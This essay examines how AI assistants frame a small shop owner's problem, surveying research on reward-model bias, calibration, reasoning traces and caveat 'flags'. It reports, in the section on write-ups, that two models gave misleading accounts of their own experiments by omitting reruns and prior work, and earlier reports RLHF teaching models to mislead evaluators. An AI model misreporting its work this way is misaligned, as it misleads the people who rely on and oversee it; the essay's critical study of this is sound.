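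In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models. They rewrote replies to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of the comparisons involving jargon or vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the added features, while a reward model favoured them.

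The researchers traced part of the problem to small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, for example, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn a slight tendency like this into a strong preference. (The same kind of data may explain less of sycophancy than many people assume, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred replies were only slightly more validating.)

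The result on vagueness is the most relevant to frames. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false, and the frame "a trust problem" is also harder to prove false. But the vague replies in their study made many broad claims, while the shop reply made one. The reward models they tested are also older than today's assistants.

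Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to show the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more of the answers, although the model was right no more often than before. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

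Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases, and it never passed the stories to the reward model. When they used whole stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they still think that training on human approval can teach models to mislead.

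The faulty version happens to resemble how assistants are trained to frame problems. A rater who compares two replies to the owner's message has not seen her order book or her courier's records, so they can reward the frame that seems more plausible but can't tell which is correct. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike the original model, it did not become less accurate as its reward rose, but it had almost no way to learn which answers were true.

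### Confidence that depends on the task

A model that often guesses could still be useful if it told the owner how sure it was. Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could do this, and describe the results in a Psychonomic Society interview, *The overconfidence of LLMs*. The models predicted football games and Oscar winners, identified sketches, and answered trivia questions that they could not look up. Overall, they were about as overconfident as people, but people's estimates of their scores usually improved after they had done a task, and the models' estimates often did not. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 12 of 20 sketches, got one right, and then estimated that it had got 16.

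More recent results vary greatly from task to task, even for closely related models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering, the same model was highly overconfident. On answers where it reported at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%.

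The gap was much larger in mathematical research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's estimates of its chance of resolving each one averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its estimates were still usually higher for the conjectures it did resolve. In the terms used for the owner's twenty diagnoses, its calibration was poor but it had some discrimination.

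Newer and more accurate models are not always better at judging whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, although two models did better than the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that for five models that reason before they answer, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for other models.

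The owner's case is probably closest to a task in which models had to decide which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written, since both require judging a person or situation from a piece of text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of five out of six leading models gave no useful sign of whether they were right. If the assistant told the owner that it was 80% sure about late deliveries, she would need to know how often it is right about shops when it says 80%, which she couldn't learn from its record on trivia.

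Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a method that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After this training, the model more often expressed uncertainty when it was wrong. But the method depends on knowing which answers are wrong, which is rarely possible with frames.

### Does a reasoning trace show where the frame came from?

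The owner could read the assistant's reasoning trace to see how it arrived at "trust", but researchers disagree about what she would learn from it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that models give better answers when they write a trace first, but that the trace doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed.

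Several experiments described in the article support her. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. In another study, strings of dots worked in place of written steps. A third study found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some models' traces had very little effect on their answers to maths questions. Kambhampati compares a trace to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

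Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismisses some earlier criticism of AI reasoning by Apple researchers as the result of a quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Bubeck invites doubters to read its reasoning. But OpenAI published only a summary of that reasoning, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw reasoning traces private.

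The solution shows that the model can find a correct proof, which Kambhampati does not dispute, but not that the trace records how the model found it. Many of the experiments on the other side used smaller, open models, so their results may not apply to the leading ones.

Mathematicians can check the proof without resolving this dispute. The owner has no proof to check, so she has more reason to care how the assistant reached its frame. Even if the trace mentions her slow emails, she can't tell whether they led the assistant to say "trust". She can still use the trace as a list of things to look into, because a suggestion can be worth checking wherever it came from.

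### Write-ups that leave out what matters

Models can also give a misleading picture of their own work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

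Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

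A reader would have got a clear account of how each method operated but little sign that it barely worked. A frame can mislead in the same way through what it selects. Epoch's researchers noticed the problem because they could examine the experiments and the transcripts, but the owner has only the reply. Still, the experiment involved one research problem and a few models, so it can't show how often write-ups mislead.

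Another test of AI research found a problem at an earlier stage. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton had a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two human papers. *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Huxiu's repost of a Nature Portfolio article, reports that the system settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. The human papers' authors scored the system's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. But the system did catch its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes to improve its results.

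### What better models change

Most participants in the experiments on AI advice used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models have improved at everyday work too. When a researcher at Epoch AI first tried to hand over his own tasks, AI failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra later scored 65% on average on a larger set of the group's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects.

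People therefore have better reason to follow an assistant today than participants in many of those experiments did. If the owner gave a leading model her courier's log and asked what share of parcels arrived late, she could reasonably rely on the figure, and she could check a few rows herself.

Some of this improvement probably carries over to frames. A model that knows more about shops should be better at recognising which details in a message are unusual. There is also some evidence that the best models can notice when a description they are given is wrong. In an experiment that Jack Clark describes on his website, AI agents had to work out the properties of an unknown material, and were given a simulator of how heat moves through it. The simulator sometimes left out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, which is a little like a frame leaving out the season. In those cases,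 only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

But those agents could run four more experiments on the material, while the assistant had only the owner's message. Training may also improve frames more slowly than it improves mathematics or code. Kambhampati points out that a program either runs or doesn't, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. The owner may never find out whether her problem really was one of trust, so neither she nor a developer could supply that signal.

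### Asking for the same frame twice

Even without knowing the right frame, a researcher could test whether an assistant's choice of frame depends on the facts. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on factual questions relies on wrong answers being less consistent than right ones. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise notes that a model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question may give incompatible answers each time. A researcher could send the owner's message to an assistant 20 times and count the different diagnoses. If "trust" came up eight times, "price" seven times and "season" five times, the diagnosis the owner read would have depended a lot on chance.

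The researcher could also keep the facts the same and change which cause the owner suspects. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) uses a similar design for laboratory results, in which the user says a teaching assistant found something wrong but gives no new evidence. If the AI assistant's frame changed whenever the owner's suspicion did, the owner would learn little about the shop from it.

These studies concern answers about facts and data, so they don't show how stable frames are. Stability is also only part of the test, because a good frame should change when the cause changes.

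## How assistants can show what a frame leaves untested

A researcher can send the coffee shop's message to an assistant twenty times, but the owner reads only one reply before deciding what to do. The assistant could help her by including a flag, a statement of which part of the reply nobody has tested. After calling the fall in orders "a trust problem", it might add that it hasn't seen evidence that the customers who stopped ordering were the ones whose parcels arrived late.

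No experiment has tried having an assistant flag what a frame leaves untested. The closest evidence comes from remedies tried on people judging an AI's answers, and only some of those helped.

### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants grew suspicious when a reply contradicted itself, and they looked for sources. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 other people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, links to three web pages, or both.

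| What Theta's reply contained | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong, from 1 to 7 | Would ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 4.92 | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.47 | 28% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 5.43 | 47% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 5.61 | 26% |

People followed bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Adding links led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while adding explanations led them to follow more of both. Replies with both an explanation and links, which many assistants give today, protected people from wrong answers hardly more than bare answers did.

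The last column is some of the most direct evidence for Nguyen's worry that clarity makes people stop inquiring. An explanation more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask anything further, even though the answer it supported was false. But many people who saw only the answer probably wanted to ask "why?", which the explanation had already addressed.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half of the continent's 430 million or so. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the wrong answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt anyway.

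Neither remedy transfers easily to frames. No web page can confirm that this particular shop has a trust problem, and a one-line frame is too short to contain a contradiction. The closest substitutes would be a pointer to the owner's own records in place of a link, and a second frame that fits the same facts in place of a contradiction.

### Arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried something like a second frame in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed each of 125 high school graduates a model's answers to eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were wrong, and few participants knew enough to solve the problems themselves. They split the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group a different kind of supporting text.

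The researchers measured "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a person accepted. Someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
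| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did, and full traces produced the same overall accuracy as arguments for and against. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People did make different kinds of mistakes, however. Those who read full traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than those who read both sides. The greater caution of the second group would suit an owner who is about to pay for a new courier.

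The differences may also be due to chance. Each group made only about 200 judgments and accepted a little over half of the answers. By a rough calculation, a gap as large as the one between 47.3% and 40.9% would occur about one time in three even if arguments on both sides had no effect. The true figure is probably higher because each person made eight of the judgments.

People also found the two-sided version less helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They rated it helpful in 72% of cases, compared with 83% for one-sided arguments. Assistants trained on such ratings will learn to argue for one side.

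Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, had already proposed giving users arguments on both sides. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model generates more text without examining how it produced the answer. Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were.

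Sarkar thinks such text can still help people think critically. He suggests that an assistant should first say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer example arguments for and against what it wrote. He reports no experiment on this format, but cites a 2023 experiment in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. In the shop example, the assistant could ask "Did the customers who left have late parcels?", which the owner can look into, instead of telling her that they left because their parcels came late.

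A second frame for the shop would give the owner no new observation of her customers, because the assistant would write both frames from the same message. The lawyers' story illustrates this limit. At best, the second frame would remind the owner of a fact she had neglected or prompt her to look for a new one.

### Committing to a view first

Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer, for example by asking them to answer the question themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues call such designs "cognitive forcing functions" and reported in 2021 that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

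Committing to an answer first doesn't always protect people, though. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most participants switched from an answer they had already committed to when GPT-5 disagreed with them on the first question. Commitment can make things worse if the assistant sees the person's guess, because it can then agree with that guess, as in Batista and Griffiths's number game.

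The owner also committed first, by sending the assistant her three probabilities, but they would have served her better as a private record. If she had written "late deliveries, 35%" on paper, she could have compared it with the 80% she felt after reading the reply and asked herself what she had learned in between. Since the assistant had her figures, it could have made the comparison for her: "You put late deliveries at 35%. I haven't given you any new facts about your shop, so I'd be careful about moving far from that."

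A related idea is to make people explain before they decide. Writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, and in Chromik and colleagues' study when a researcher was watching. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, tested whether this would also change what people planned to do. They asked 170 students to rate how well they understood ChatGPT and how likely they were to submit its text as their own work. Eighty then wrote out, step by step, how ChatGPT produces text. The other 90 read a warning, based on a real university message, about fraud, invented sources and the risk of being caught by detectors.

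The students who explained ChatGPT then rated their understanding lower, as expected. Those who read the warning rated theirs higher (p = 0.012), even though the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works. Elsayed and Verheyen think these students may have felt that they ought to understand ChatGPT better after reading about it, or may have taken "understanding ChatGPT" to mean knowing what it is good for. In about 36% of the written explanations, students had made that mistake and described how to use ChatGPT instead of how it works.

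Neither exercise changed how likely students said they were to submit ChatGPT's text. Their ratings started low, averaging 2.9 out of 7, so they had little room to fall. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a remedy by whether it makes people feel humbler. An owner who tried to explain how late parcels drive customers away might admit she understood it less well than she thought and still change her courier the same afternoon.

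### Disclaimers, stated confidence and flags

Many assistants already display a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", and some state how confident they are. A flag is more specific than either, and each kind of caution can correct a different fault.

A general disclaimer is the same under every reply. Suppose it lowered the owner's confidence in each of her twenty diagnoses by 20 points, the same amount the assistant's clear replies had added. Her calibration would be perfect again, but she would be no better at telling which diagnoses to act on. In practice, she would probably stop reading the disclaimer.

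Stated confidence can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it varies from reply to reply with the model's accuracy. It did so when Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its internal probability. This may not lead to better decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and others in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People still could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

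Another weakness of attaching a percentage to a frame is that it shows how much doubt remains but not where the doubt comes from. Suppose one assistant has compared the courier's log with the shop's orders and found that most of the lost customers had late parcels. It is only 70% sure that late deliveries are the cause, because a rival shop had a sale in the same month. Another assistant has read only the owner's message and is also 70% sure, because that is roughly how often it expects shops like this one to have delivery trouble. The owner should respond to the first by finding out about the sale and to the second by opening the log, but both would write "I am 70% sure", so she can't tell which to do.

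The 70% would also be ambiguous. "I am 70% sure this is a trust problem" could mean that late parcels were the main cause, or that some customers had lost faith in the shop for whatever reason.

A flag such as "I haven't seen your delivery records" shows the owner what the assistant hasn't checked, which a percentage doesn't, but she may still need the percentage. If the assistant thinks late deliveries are very unlikely, she should know that before she spends an evening on the log. The flag and the percentage work best together, provided the assistant first states its frame as a claim specific enough that it could be, say, 70% sure of it.

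### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude should admit uncertainty or ignorance when it is relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, "deceptive framing" or "selective emphasis". It should also encourage users to think independently and reach their own conclusions.

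These rules would count against the original shop reply, which flatly denied that the owner had a pricing problem. They apply less to the more cautious version, "Try looking at the fall as a trust problem." It conveys no undue confidence, and an assistant that offers it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The constitution's section on honesty has no explicit rule that Claude should separate its interpretation of a problem from the evidence for it.

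In a similar example from Anthropic, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer assumes the practice of tarot. Someone who asks about tarot knows that they are asking within a system of interpretation, and can also ask whether it works. The owner, however, asked a plain question about her orders, and the reply brought in a frame that she may not have recognised as one. Applied to frames, the tarot rule would mean that an assistant needs to point out an assumption only when the user can't already see it.

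*Claude's Constitution* is also a statement of aims. On the web page that presents it, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

OpenAI has an equivalent document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That definition covers admitting uncertainty, but it doesn't distinguish doubt about a fact from an untested interpretation.

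An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec came closer to making that distinction. The blogger Mowshowitz lists its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and a separate rule to express uncertainty. An assistant that stated its assumptions to the owner would come close to flagging what the frame leaves untested. But both rules were guidelines, the weakest kind of rule in the document.

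Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and describes its guidelines as weak defaults that context can override. He also quotes a passage, relevant to the shop, that encourages the model to consider how users might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think more carefully, and to help them reflect without deciding for them. Offering a rival frame would be one way to do this. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

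### The shop reply, rewritten

An assistant that wanted to keep the useful part of the original reply and flag the rest could write:

> You've told me that repeat orders fell from 30% to 22% of all orders, that you raised your prices, and that some parcels came late. I haven't seen your records. You could see this as a trust problem, because regulars come back to a shop they can rely on. That assumes the people who stopped ordering are the ones whose parcels came late. It could also be a value problem, if they still trust you but no longer think the coffee is worth the price, or it could just be the time of year. The easiest way to start finding out is to compare your order history with the courier's log and see whether repeat orders fell mainly among customers who'd had a late delivery.

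Nobody has tested this proposed format on people. It begins with what the owner observed, then gives the frame and its assumptions, then a rival frame, and ends with a test. Palod and colleagues' experiment weakly supports including the rival frame, and Kim and colleagues' result on links gives some support for including the pointer to the log. The other parts follow from the difference between a frame and evidence, and they may not work on a busy reader.

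It helps to state the observation exactly. The owner knows only that repeat orders make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose regulars used to place 300 of 1,000 orders a month and now place 300 of 1,364. Their share has fallen from 30% to 22% because the shop has gained new customers, and no regulars have left. In that case she has neither a trust problem nor a pricing problem, and she could quickly confirm this by checking her order history.

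The reply also includes the season, which the original left out, and explains what "trust" must mean for the frame to be useful.

### What the courier's log could tell her

The proposed test works because late parcels should have driven away mainly the customers who received them. The new prices and the season affected everyone, so either should have driven away customers with late and punctual deliveries alike. Suppose 60 of the shop's regulars had a late parcel and 140 did not. If 24 of the 60 (40%) have stopped ordering, but only 14 of the 140 (10%), the losses are concentrated among customers who had late parcels, as we would expect if late deliveries were the cause.

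Assume, as with the bicycle customers, that the pattern has an 80% chance of appearing if late deliveries are the main cause and a 20% chance otherwise. Finding it would raise the owner's confidence from 35% to about 68%. If the pattern didn't appear, the likelihood ratio would be 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and her confidence would drop to about 12%.

Before she opens the log, she should think the pattern has a 41% chance of appearing (80% of 35%, plus 20% of 65%). Her confidence after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, averages to the 35% she started from. This is true of any fair test. If she could be sure in advance that a test would make her more confident, she ought to be more confident already. The original reply made her surer of late deliveries without testing that idea in a way that could have counted against it.

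The 80% and 20% are guesses, and the pattern could appear for other reasons. Perhaps the customers who live farthest away get the most late parcels and also pay the most for postage, so the price rise finally made them leave. The test also can't separate the effect of price from the effect of the season. If the owner has already raised her confidence because her bicycle customers stayed loyal, she shouldn't count those customers again when she finds them in the log.

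Even an imperfect test is valuable to her. With the same costs as before and 35% confidence, checking the log and switching only if it points to late deliveries would gain her about £1,010 on average and take an evening's work. The £1,000 survey of former customers would leave her with an average gain of only £750.

If she is already 80% sure, she has no reason to check the same log. An unfavourable result would lower her confidence only to 50%, and switching would still gain her £1,000 on average, so she would change couriers whatever she found. A flag therefore needs to come in the same reply as the frame. Once the frame has convinced her, she can reasonably decline to run an easy, sensible test that the assistant suggests.

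### Why flags might fail

The rewritten reply has about 125 words, several times as many as the original. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them judge which were right, so the assistant could use a shorter version: "This could be a trust problem, but I haven't seen whether the customers who left were the ones with late parcels. You could check that in your courier's log." This version leaves out the rival frame and the season but keeps the assumption and the test, and the owner can ask for more.

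Many users will ignore even a short flag. Of the 308 people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 never clicked on a link, although each of them saw four replies that had links. Clicking seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, though, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Participants in the earlier study clicked 64% of the time, compared with 26% in this one, but they were thinking aloud for a researcher, whereas nobody is watching the owner.

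She takes in a flag just by reading the reply, whereas she has to open a link. Running the test is harder, but the assistant can help by offering to compare the two files if she uploads them. She could then get evidence about the frame without having to find a free evening.

Constant hedging is a more serious danger. If an assistant hedges every reply in the same words, the hedges become another general disclaimer and may put people off good advice along with bad. Palod and colleagues mention a study by Bo and others in which several interventions made people rely less on a model when it was wrong but did not make them better at choosing when to rely on it. Anthropic also regards deliberately vague, noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone as a breach of honesty.

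A specific flag can remain useful despite some repetition because its content changes. "I haven't seen your courier's log" and "I don't know whether a competitor opened nearby" prompt the owner to check different things, even if every reply she reads contains one or the other. But an assistant could write flags by formula, naming any data it lacks, such as the shop's electricity bills, whether or not the data matters to her decision. The flag should name the assumption that would change her decision if it proved false, and finding that assumption takes some of the same judgment as finding a good frame.

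The hardest problem is that a neat list of caveats may reassure the reader. The students who read a warning about ChatGPT felt that they understood it better. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a wrong answer raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43, and fewer of them wanted to ask a follow-up question, though most had not opened any of the links. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made the answers more credible. An owner who reads what the assistant observed, assumed, compared and proposed may likewise conclude that the work has been thorough, even though nobody has yet done anything beyond writing the paragraph.

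Offering a rival frame has a similar risk. An assistant that leans towards "trust" could pick a weak alternative, perhaps that customers disliked the new logo, and the owner would feel surer about trust only because the alternative was so implausible. The alternative should be the explanation she would turn to next if the first one failed. For her, that is price, which she originally thought more likely than late deliveries.

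Ending the reply with the test might limit the reassurance, because an unanswered question is harder to mistake for a finding, but this is also a guess. An experiment could give some owners the original reply and others the rewritten one, then record how many opened their records before spending any money. Asking owners whether the rewritten reply seemed more honest would not show whether it worked, since they could find it honest and still not open their records.

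### When a flag is unnecessary

Most frames don't need a warning about what they leave untested. If the owner asks for five ways to think about her shop, she knows she is getting suggestions, and Anthropic likewise doesn't treat brainstormed ideas as sincere claims. If she has uploaded the courier's log and the assistant has compared it with her orders, the assistant should report what it found without the warning.

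A flag may also be a distraction when the user can judge the answer unaided. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they already knew how to solve each problem. Those who said they did judged correctly 80% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 62% of the time when they also saw arguments for and against it. Those who thought they might solve it given more time judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with the arguments. The samples were small, especially for those who said they knew how to solve the problem, but it makes sense that an argument against something a person knows to be right would mostly confuse them.

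The assistant can also leave out the flag when no result would change what the user does. Suppose the owner's courier offers to move her to a faster service for the same price. She would accept whether her customers had left because of late parcels, the price of the coffee or the time of year, so she doesn't need to spend an evening checking the log to find out which.
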